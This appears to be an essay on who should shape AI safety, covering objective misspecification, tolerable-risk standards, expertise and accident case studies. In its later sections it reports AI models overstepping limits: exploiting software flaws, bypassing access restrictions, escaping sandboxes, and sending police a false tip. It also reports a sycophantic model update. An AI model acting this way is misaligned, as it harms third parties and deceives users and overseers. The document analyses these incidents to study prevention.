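| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

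The score rises throughout, but the true value climbs to its maximum of 20 and then falls below its starting point. Someone who watched only the score would miss that fall.

Adding attributes to the objective helps in this example. An objective that mentions only revenue leads to a true value of 10, while one that mentions three attributes leaves each at about 5.77, for a true value of 17.3. This is a formal reason to consult widely, since the people who write an objective are likely to overlook things that matter mainly to others. But any attribute still missing goes to zero, and in many settings the minimum is much worse than zero. A second theorem covers those settings. It assumes, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, for any outcome, however bad, the system will end up with a worse one if an omitted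 attribute can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't draw this conclusion about consultation. Their model contains one person, and they leave combining many people's preferences to later work. They recommend that the person keep revising the objective. In the example, a small amount of resources at the start does seven times as much good when spent on revenue as when spent on well-being, so leaving well-being out is reasonable at first, but it becomes a mistake once the four are equal. They prove that repeated revision can guarantee improvement up to that point if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. If this carries over to real products, it favours a permanent way for users to complain over a single consultation before launch, because users may well notice a decline in their community before it appears in a company's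 data.

A longer list can also do damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay at an intermediate stage or go on to a final goal, which brings a large reward followed by a very long time earning little. If the stated objective gives the intermediate stage even a twentieth of the final reward, the best policy is to stay there indefinitely. Patients who asked a company to reward its chatbot for quick replies as well as for good health might be making this kind of mistake, and someone with technical training would have to spot it. Another remedy is to limit how hard a system optimises, for which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among others. This takes more than engineering, because someone still has to know where to stop, which in the example is at 5.

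### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

Engineers outside AI have long had a definition of safety that includes a social judgement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish Guide 51 for the committees that write product standards. The guide, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". ISO/IEC confirmed the guide as current in July 2025.

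Under this definition, measuring a product can't by itself show that it is safe. The guide also calls for reviews of the tolerable level, especially when new technology makes further improvement affordable, so a model that was safe enough last year could no longer be safe enough today, even if its weights haven't changed. The guide discourages the word "safe" because the public tends to hear it as a promise that nothing will go wrong. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example. A developer that followed this advice would state what its model resists instead of calling it safe.

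The definition does not demand public participation. The guide lists society's values among the factors that can determine tolerable risk, but it also lists cost-effectiveness, suitability for purpose and what is achievable, which all call for technical knowledge. It does not specify who speaks for society, and a parliament, a regulator or a panel of citizens could each claim to. The experience of end users is one of the guide's eleven examples of the knowledge a committee should assemble.

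The guide gives some support to people who want to reduce risk by working on the model. Designers must first try to make the product itself less dangerous, then add guards, and lastly give users information, because guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. For the medical chatbot, that would mean trying to train a model that recognises strokes before relying on a disclaimer. Engineers would do much of the work of reaching the target that society sets.

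### Disagreements that measurement cannot settle

Lazar and Nelson wanted more than social input into the target. They held that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI, including dangers that have not yet appeared. This is more plausible as a claim about the whole research programme, since researchers could solve every problem they set themselves and still have chosen the wrong problems. It is hard to defend if it means that technical work achieves nothing by itself, because an engineer who removes a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen has limited one danger.

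Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz developed a fuller argument in the 2021 version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They compare "safe" to "heap". Take grains away from a heap of sand one at a time, and at some point it stops being a heap, but it is hard to say when. They find three responses to such vagueness among people who work on AI:

- **There is an exact boundary, and we don't yet know where it is.** On this view more data will help, so researchers try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. That works badly where behaviour is hard to observe, or where observing it would itself be an intrusion.
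- **Some values can't be ranked against each other at all.** People who think so tend to refuse certain systems outright, as some critics do with facial recognition. Refusal leaves open what anyone should build instead.
- **The boundary is wherever a community agrees to draw it.** This leads to agreed measures, for example of bias. Communities disagree, though, and the designer ends up having to choose between them.

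Their example in the 2019 version is Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gave it a set of arrest photographs and searched for members of Congress. Of the members the service wrongly matched, 40 per cent were people of colour, a disproportionate share. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a serious task.

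This dispute was partly about facts, so repeating the test at the recommended threshold and finding out which thresholds police forces actually use would have narrowed it. But the two sides could have agreed on every error rate and still disagreed about safety, because they used different standards, and testing the software can't show which standard should count. Amazon judged the service by its specifications and by Amazon's agreements with customers, while the ACLU judged it by what might happen to the people in the photographs, who had not agreed to anything.

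Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz propose organised dissent, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that dissent in a democracy is feedback that a law or policy needs changing. They want affected people to be able to object when developers define the problem, choose what the model will represent, and decide what to optimise and how to test it. If people still object at the design stage, not building the system should remain an option. After launch, people should have both *exit*, the ability to leave without suffering for it, and *voice*, a way to make proposals that the operator must consider. Someone who depends on a social media platform can't easily leave, and therefore needs more voice.

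This would let users of the recommendation system report that diversity was disappearing. But Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz call deliberation the goal of AI safety as well as the procedure for achieving it. Calling it the goal goes too far, because people can deliberate well about a system that later causes harm.

Others object to widening the subject. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, complained in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that reducing existential risk to civilisation is obviously different from adjusting who appears in generated pictures of car mechanics. He thought that confusing the two helped people whose real interest was diversity policy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that any effort to prevent harm from AI should be judged on its merits, which include the size of the harm. Someone could therefore accept their broad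 definition and still spend nearly all the money on preventing extinction. Solana does have a point about influence, because a broader definition brings more people into the decisions whether or not the budget changes.

### Contributing to a field and conversing in it

Some risks take specialist knowledge even to describe. A citizen can object to a camera on her street, but she is unlikely to raise the possibility that a model has learned to recognise when someone is testing it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) addressed the general problem in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, well before it arose for AI. They accepted that people without scientific credentials often have something to contribute to technical decisions, but thought their colleagues had failed to explain where their participation should stop. Collins and Evans (2019) later recalled that the dominant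 idea at the time was to reduce the influence of experts and give ordinary citizens more rights.

Collins and Evans separate two grounds for taking part, expertise and a stake in the outcome. Expertise can come from experience without any certificate, but only small groups have it. A stake in the outcome gives people political rights whatever they know. Scientists count as experts only within their own speciality, and outside it they have the same standing as everyone else. An unqualified carer who has spent years with stroke patients would therefore be an expert on how those patients describe their symptoms, while a leading machine learning researcher would be a member of the public on that question.

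Collins and Evans also distinguish *contributory expertise*, which is enough to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, which is enough to converse with the people who do it. Collins is the standard example of interactional expertise. He spent years studying physicists who were searching for gravitational waves. According to a review in American Scientist, he learned to discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he could not do the experiments or the mathematics.

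Tasks in AI safety differ in the expertise they require. Finding a hidden tendency in a model's weights takes contributory expertise in machine learning, so a panel of patients can't help with it. Checking whether a test resembles a real clinic takes someone who knows clinics from experience and can talk to the people who built the test. Judging whether a risk is tolerable takes neither kind of expertise, but somebody has to explain the risk first. A patient signing a consent form can decide whether to accept an operation's death rate even though he could not have worked it out himself, provided that the surgeon's explanation is honest and he can ask questions, which also made the difference in Irving and Askell's second debate.

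The arrangement depends on the people in the middle, who are hard to identify. *On interactional expertise*, a philosophical critique, objects that Collins's category treats activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators as equal knowers, which may make the category useless. In AI, a lobbyist could pick up the vocabulary of model evaluation in a few weeks, and citizens who rely on his explanation may be unable to tell him from someone who has spent years in a laboratory.

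### Slow, unrepresentative or captured

Collins and Evans warn that referring technical decisions to the widest democratic process risks "technological paralysis", while leaving them to the best experts invites popular opposition. Paralysis is a serious danger for AI, since a company could easily replace a model before a public consultation about it had finished. But Collins and Evans also point out that politics moves faster than scientific agreement. A government that relies on experts will often have to act while they are still arguing, so excluding the public doesn't by itself produce a quick and settled answer.

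How much delay matters depends on the decision. Irving and Askell believe that when people disagree about a question, an advanced AI can usually do nothing and let them deliberate further. They contrast this with a driver whose brakes have failed, who must swerve one way or the other. The medical chatbot falls somewhere in between. Nobody has to release it this month, but some of the people who have strokes in the meantime might have had good advice from it.

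Participants may also fail to represent the people they stand for. An account of the 2023 workshop by Stanford Ethics in Society calls community advocacy groups a notable omission from much work on AI safety, but leaves their precise role open. Under Collins and Evans's distinction, a group that has handled hundreds of complaints about a benefits algorithm has expertise in how it fails, which is a good reason to listen to the group but doesn't by itself entitle it to decide for every claimant. Irving and Askell would like to identify good judges and rely on them more, but they warn that the method of selecting for this ability could introduce a bias of its own.

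Capture is the objection that supporters of participation take most seriously. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz acknowledge concerns that organisations are co-opting participatory design and stripping it of its essence. They propose giving participants more power, through democratic structures that can impose oversight on companies and governments. This would deal with the problem if it were done, but they also observe that a small number of technology companies control much of AI research and infrastructure. A company that finds consultation useful mainly for its reputation has no reason to give participants a veto, so their power would probably have to come from law.

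Legal approaches also rely on professionals. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends senior posts for safety staff, and *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes official approval before deployment. According to Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights relies partly on audits by independent institutions. These measures could all make AI safer, and they all mean more work for managers, lawyers and auditors. A patient might have no more say under such a system than under one run by engineers. By Collins and Evans's reasoning, a lawyer's knowledge of liability qualifies her to help draft the rules, but she has the same standing as any other citizen in deciding how many missed strokes are acceptable.

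Safety assurances from engineers or auditors may also fail to address people's objections. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz mention that Waymo, the self-driving car company, regularly published safety reports. Residents of Phoenix were still angry because nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be part of the test.

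## What accident investigations show

After an accident, investigators can ask what would have prevented it and who knew enough to say so. Researchers can use the findings to check claims about who should take part in AI safety against real events. Engineers have studied accidents involving aircraft, reactors and medical machines this way for decades, and researchers now apply many of the resulting ideas to AI.

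### Accidents without a broken part

System safety is the engineering discipline that analyses how whole systems, including the people in them, reach harmful states. Its practitioners first list the *losses* they want to avoid, such as a patient's death. They then look for *hazards*, which are states that come just before a loss and will lead to one if conditions are bad enough. Engineers can address a hazard before anyone gets hurt by redesigning the system so that it can't enter that state or by adding a control that gets it out.

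Suppose the medical chatbot's specification requires it to give good advice within thirty seconds of receiving a description of symptoms, and the app's specification requires it to log out anyone who sends nothing for two minutes. A man having a stroke types slowly with his one good hand. The app logs him out before he finishes, so he gives up and goes to bed. The loss is brain damage that earlier treatment would have limited, and the hazard is a stroke patient cut off from advice. Both programs met their specifications, so testing each against its own specification would find nothing wrong.

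Cases like this are why Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, calls safety an *emergent* property. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, R. Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs, explains that such a property is simple to describe for the whole system but needlessly complicated to describe in terms of its parts. For example, "stroke patients can get advice in time" is a short statement about the chatbot, the app and the patient together, and no line of the chatbot's code corresponds to it. Kroll and colleagues consider testing the parts necessary but not sufficient.

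Leveson's method for finding hazards, STAMP, begins with a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. The diagram includes managers and regulators as well as machines. The analyst then searches it for ways a hazard could arise. The company behind the chatbot controls the app through updates and learns about problems from complaints, but a user who gives up may never complain. Leveson designed the method partly to avoid estimating the probability of an accident, which she thinks nobody can know.

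The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that in complex systems, parts that each work correctly can interact in ways no designer foresaw, which makes some accidents a normal result of the design. Safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. In 2024, for example, a badly formatted update to a security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Leveson answers that a safeguard can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity.

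Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, in which a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Her term *normalisation of deviance* describes how an organisation comes to accept a degraded state as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. A few engineers had warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, but their warnings went unheeded because of pressure at NASA and its contractor. These engineers had the right knowledge and took part in the discussions, but they lacked the power to stop the launch.

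### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Although a part had failed, the software responded to the reading as its designers intended. The hazard came from the combination of software acting on a false reading, an aircraft near the ground, and a crew who couldn't tell why the nose kept dropping.

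According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new software. The company argued to regulators that the software's successful use in the KC-46 military tanker was enough evidence. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, while the airliner's relied on one, and Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences. Regulators grounded the airliners for well over a year.

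Boeing assumed that a component with a good safety record in one aircraft would be safe in another. A hospital would make the same mistake if it chose a language model for its stroke clinic based on the model's good record in customer service. Preventing the crashes required several kinds of knowledge. Engineers could say how often such a sensor fails, but airline pilots knew better how a crew reacts when several alarms sound at once.

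### Failures that recur in AI

Kroll and colleagues argue that people who build and use AI are repeating six organisational failures that safety researchers have documented for decades.

| Failure | Earlier example | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Before the Challenger launch, NASA lost sight of the safe temperature range. | Developers treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety. |
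| Bad incentives | Boeing put business goals ahead of safety work on the 737 MAX. | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto. |
| Permanent rush | Operators at Chernobyl delayed a safety test into the night so that nearby factories could meet their quotas. | Companies invoke an "AI race" and release test versions that others come to depend on. |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a stress test gave an unwelcome result. | Managers sideline research on harms or send it through the legal department. |
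| Safe parts mistaken for a safe system | At Chernobyl, small and poorly recorded changes to the control rods interacted with the way operators ran the reactor. | Developers leave safety to filters and guard models. |
| Passing responsibility down | Many people blamed the pilots for the crash of Air France flight 447, although the autopilot and crew had worked badly together. | A nurse takes the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's bad advice. |

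The evidence for the last column is uneven. Some of it describes the industry's habits in general terms, which shows that they resemble those behind past disasters but not how often they cause harm. The best-documented accident concerns who is held responsible. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person with a bicycle after its software failed to recognise them, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. People who only supervise a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing, so they make poor backups. A hospital that assigns a nurse to supervise an AI system may therefore have someone to blame when it fails, without making patients much safer.

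### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

A model widely used in American health care selected patients with complex needs for extra help. It predicted what each patient's care would cost, and the people using it treated a high predicted cost as a sign of serious illness. Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs her insurer $9,000 a year. The other can't take time off work for appointments and costs $5,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first woman as needier.

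Kroll and colleagues report that structural inequalities lead Black patients in the United States to spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who published the finding in 2019, calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

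The harm depended on what people did with the prediction. If a hospital had used the model only to plan next year's budget, its predictions might have been useful and largely harmless. They became dangerous when people used them to decide who got a scarce place in a programme. The developers had thought about bias but missed that their choice of what to predict was hiding it. The model met its objective, but that objective left out what mattered, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof.

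Community nurses, social workers and the patients themselves could have told the developers that some very ill people rarely see a doctor, but they could not easily have said how large the effect was. Measuring it required researchers who had records of both spending and illness and knew to compare them.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

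OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them rewarded the model for the kind of answer that users gave a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Leveson's accidents can involve sound parts that interact badly, and here the parts were changes to the training of one model. Such interactions can therefore occur inside a model's weights too, where a test of the model alone might detect them.

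The way ChatGPT was deployed and used made its sycophancy more serious. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Many had begun asking it for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not made a primary focus. ChatGPT could also remember things about its users, and OpenAI saw some cases in which this made the sycophancy worse.

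Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company was researching emotional reliance. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model, and some of them said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their concerns against the favourable test results and user feedback and decided to launch, which it now calls the wrong decision.

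The favourable numbers deserved less weight than they got. OpenAI had trained the model partly on whether users liked its answers, and its trial partly measured the same thing, so a model that had become too agreeable would be expected to do well. The testers' impression was vague, but it was one of the few pieces of evidence that didn't depend on users' immediate approval.

A psychotherapist, who knows that people in distress may welcome agreement that harms them, could have made that impression more precise. They could also have proposed conversations to test, such as one with a man who is furious with his brother and wants help writing a letter to end all contact. Users took part in huge numbers, but only through ratings. The man could give the letter a thumbs-up that evening, but he would have no way to report regretting it months later.

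OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems of this kind even when the numbers look good. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed in advance to treat it as decisive. Large software companies similarly set an allowance for failures to keep their services running, and engineers can delay new features when a service exceeds it. Managers can usually overrule the engineers, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

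### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that the company's Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching webpages.

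A small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then carry them out, and on 18 July it reached a page about the murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote in the police form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the website contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty.

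The Philadelphia police system marked the AI model's fake murder tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets tips. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the incident and another nine to notify the police, 81 in total, so quicker reporting could have shortened the delay by nine days at most. The White House now requires companies to disclose such incidents (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*), but companies can disclose only the incidents they detect.

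Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report to what it calls persistence, where Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The tip doesn't fit that pattern, since nothing was in the model's way. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the example became a false witness statement because the setting connected it to a working form. In Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing argument, the attacker hides the facts that make an email harmful, but here the page showed the model that the form went to the police.

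The prohibitions mostly concern accounts, money and damage to websites. A detective or someone who runs a crisis line would probably have noticed what was missing, because they know how much work a single plausible message can cause. A lawyer might have added a ban on false statements to the authorities. The families of murder victims could have said how serious they thought the incident was. Anthropic described the impact of its cases as minimal, while the police said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Counting the hours that detectives lost would not settle which description is fairer.

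### One change at each level

In all three cases, a single change to the model, the setting or the organisation would probably have prevented or greatly reduced the harm.

| Case | Model | System or setting | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care algorithm | Train it to predict illness instead of cost. | Have clinicians choose patients from their medical records, without using the score. | Require a comparison of scores with actual illness, by race, before anyone uses them. |
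| GPT-4o update | Leave the thumbs-up signal out of training. | Add instructions that discourage flattery. | Let testers' unease delay a launch until someone has investigated it. |
| False tip | Train the model never to invent evidence for the police. | Run the test on saved copies of webpages. | Require someone outside the team to approve any test on live websites. |

Some of these changes would have been more likely to prevent the harm than others. OpenAI thinks that several training changes may have contributed, so leaving out the thumbs-up signal might not have been enough. The company tried new instructions on the Sunday after the release, which reduced much of the harm, but it still withdrew the update the next day. Using saved copies of webpages would certainly have stopped the false tip, because a form submitted on a saved page wouldn't have reached anyone.

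The table also shows that an accident can't always be traced to a single level. If either a better model or a disconnected form would have prevented the false tip, people who blame the model and people who blame the setting can both be right. That leaves the question of where a change would be cheapest, most reliable and most widely useful. Using saved pages protects the public from one kind of test. A model that won't invent evidence is safer in every product that contains it, but training is a less dependable remedy than disconnecting a form.

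Anthropic's response covered both training and testing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company was modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. It also added a validation step for future tests and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

### Where investigators stop

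Anyone investigating the false tip can keep asking why it happened. Claude sent the form partly because its instructions allowed it. Whoever wrote the instructions presumably didn't think of tip lines. The gap might have remained because nobody else reviewed the instructions, and the team might have skipped a review because it was hurrying to keep up with competitors. Whether investigators blame the model, its instructions or the market depends on how far back they trace the causes.

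Kroll and colleagues don't look for a single root cause, which avoids part of this problem. They also acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its surroundings is hard to define, and that an analysis holds only within the boundary it draws. People can draw that boundary to suit themselves. American carmakers once promoted safety through "engineering, education and enforcement", by which they meant better roads, better drivers and stricter policing. This left out the design of the car, an omission the campaigner Ralph Nader attacked in 1965. Organisational researchers also have a professional interest in finding that organisations matter.

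In four earlier incidents, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not as four failures by models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which discusses the three incidents the company had reported in July, accepts much of the organisational criticism and admits that the company relied largely on a single layer of defence. But it also identifies two faults in the models. They may have interpreted signs of the real internet in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to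 complete a narrow task.

Investigators can also explain only the accidents that someone finds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A broader search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

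OpenAI and Anthropic investigated themselves in these cases, and they controlled the records and decided what to publish. Aviation investigators have flight recorders, but software companies seldom keep good records of why they made a decision, according to Kroll and colleagues. Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR, an outside evaluator, on an independent review of the break-ins. In a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight group, welcomed the October disclosures but said they showed the need for independent verification.

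### The benefit of hindsight

Warnings are easier to recognise once the outcome is known. OpenAI's testers look prescient because the update went wrong, but the company doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they feel uneasy about nine launches in ten, their unease is weak evidence that any particular launch will go wrong, and overruling them was more reasonable than it now appears.

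The list of six failures has the same problem. Suppose nine in ten disasters followed a rushed schedule. That would be strong evidence against rushing if only two in ten uneventful projects were rushed, but no evidence if nine in ten were. A collection of disasters can't show how many uneventful projects were rushed. This gap favours organisational explanations most, because investigators can find missed deadlines, budget disputes and ignored memos at nearly every large company, while evidence about what a model's weights contributed is much harder to obtain.

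Kroll and colleagues point out that an accident proves something was unsafe, but a year without one doesn't prove safety. They also say that researchers have done little to test whether popular measures, such as documenting how a company built its datasets, make anyone safer. Their recommendations are sensible precautions, but case histories alone can't show how much harm each one would prevent.

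### Parts that look for a way round

In the disasters that shaped system safety, only the people had goals. Parts such as rubber seals failed without trying to get around the safeguards. Some researchers fear that advanced AI will be different, because it may pursue aims of its own and work against the controls people place on it.

Kroll and colleagues reject questions that treat AI itself as the disaster or that concern inventions nobody has made yet, especially when these questions distract people from how the parts of real systems interact. They also regard surprising behaviour in complicated software as a familiar engineering problem rather than evidence of new capabilities. The health-care algorithm supports their view, since it did serious harm without anything resembling a goal beyond its prediction.

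But their rejection leaves out the most disputed case. Supporters of the strong model view say that a capable system might find a way past each new safeguard, and accidents involving seals and control rods can't show whether they are right. Anthropic's October cases are small but real. In one, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used the script to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and exploited it to run commands. An engineer listing what could happen when the tool was unavailable might well have foreseen only that the analysis would fail.

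System safety has long experience with one kind of part that pursues goals, namely people. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume that the people in a system were generally acting in good faith and trying to avoid failure. That is a fair assumption about pilots, who are on board the aircraft, but the two sides disagree about whether it holds for an advanced AI. The method doesn't rule out studying deception, so leaving it out is a choice. The definitions of loss and hazard don't assume good faith, and an engineer could use Leveson's diagrams to ask what would happen if one of the controllers were trying to deceive the others.

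Unlike a single accident, an experiment can separate the model's contribution from the setting's. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments in which cheating could earn a reward, then tested it in simulations based partly on two recent security incidents. One involved Claude in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other was OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. In the same simulations, the model before this training and several publicly available Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree, so the difference came from the weights.

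The 80 environments came from Anthropic's real supply of training tasks, which the company says it was producing faster than it could check by spring 2026. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Automated monitors had correctly identified some flawed tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and the tasks stayed in use. Hurried work of this kind can give a model a dangerous disposition, which stays in the weights wherever the company sends them.

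## Trials that keep the model fixed and change the people or the setting

Anthropic's experiment with flawed training environments changed a model's weights and kept the simulated setting the same. Researchers can also do the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and changing who uses the model, how well those people are prepared, or what software surrounds it. If the results differ, the model alone doesn't determine them.

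Such a difference would count against the strong model view, but the model could still matter, because a better one might improve everyone's results. If patients choose for themselves whether to consult a chatbot, those who do may be younger or less ill than those who don't. The best trials avoid this problem by assigning people at random.

Most of the large trials have been in medicine, probably because doctors are used to running them and can often agree on what a good answer is. Lawyers or teachers using the same models might get different results.

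### Members of the public with a chatbot

In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, 32 per cent of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 per cent said that a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people make that decision with a chatbot's help. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of model behind most chatbots.)

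Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed unanimously on the best course of action for each, using a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly divided them into four groups that each resembled the national population. Participants imagined being the patient, decided what to do, and named the conditions they had in mind. One group consulted GPT-4o, one Llama 3 and one Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

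When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, but the two did not differ significantly in their choice of action. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

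The drop from 94.9 to 34.5 per cent probably overstates the improvement that better conversations could bring. When tested alone, the models were given a complete, orderly account that no patient would type, and they may have listed more conditions than the participants, who named 1.33 on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because both groups were people doing the same task. It suggests that in 2024 a typical person using one of these chatbots was no better at deciding what to do than one using a search engine.

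### Where the information was lost

The transcripts show how often each model mentioned a relevant condition during its conversations, which helps to locate the problem.

| Cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
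| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The loss averaged about 26 percentage points before the model mentioned a relevant condition, and at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. More than half of the loss therefore came after the model had mentioned one.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model might suggest. One participant seems to have held symptoms back on purpose to check the model's answer against them.

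The models made mistakes of their own. One focused on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia. Another recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Adam Mahdi, who co-led the study, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that nobody knows why such small changes in wording had such a large effect.

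The later loss, when people choose among the chatbot's suggestions, is easier to overlook. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7 per cent were correct, little better than picking at random from the suggestions. The man with the numb arm could have the same trouble if the chatbot mentions both a stroke and a trapped nerve, because he would still have to decide which to worry about, the very question he needed help with.

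Both the users and the models contributed to these failures. Doctors learn to interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and a model that asked better questions and said plainly which possibility was most urgent might have prevented many of the failures. The models had enough medical knowledge for most of these cases, but they fell short partly in conversational skill, which training might improve and which a test of medical knowledge doesn't measure.

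### Why cheaper tests missed the problem

Trials with people take time and money, so developers would like to predict their results from something quicker and cheaper. Bean and colleagues tried two substitutes. One was a set of 236 multiple-choice questions, matched to the conditions in their scenarios, from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed. But in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using that model got the scenario right. Scores on the questions were largely uncorrelated with people's results, so a developer couldn't predict those results by subtracting a constant from the benchmark score.

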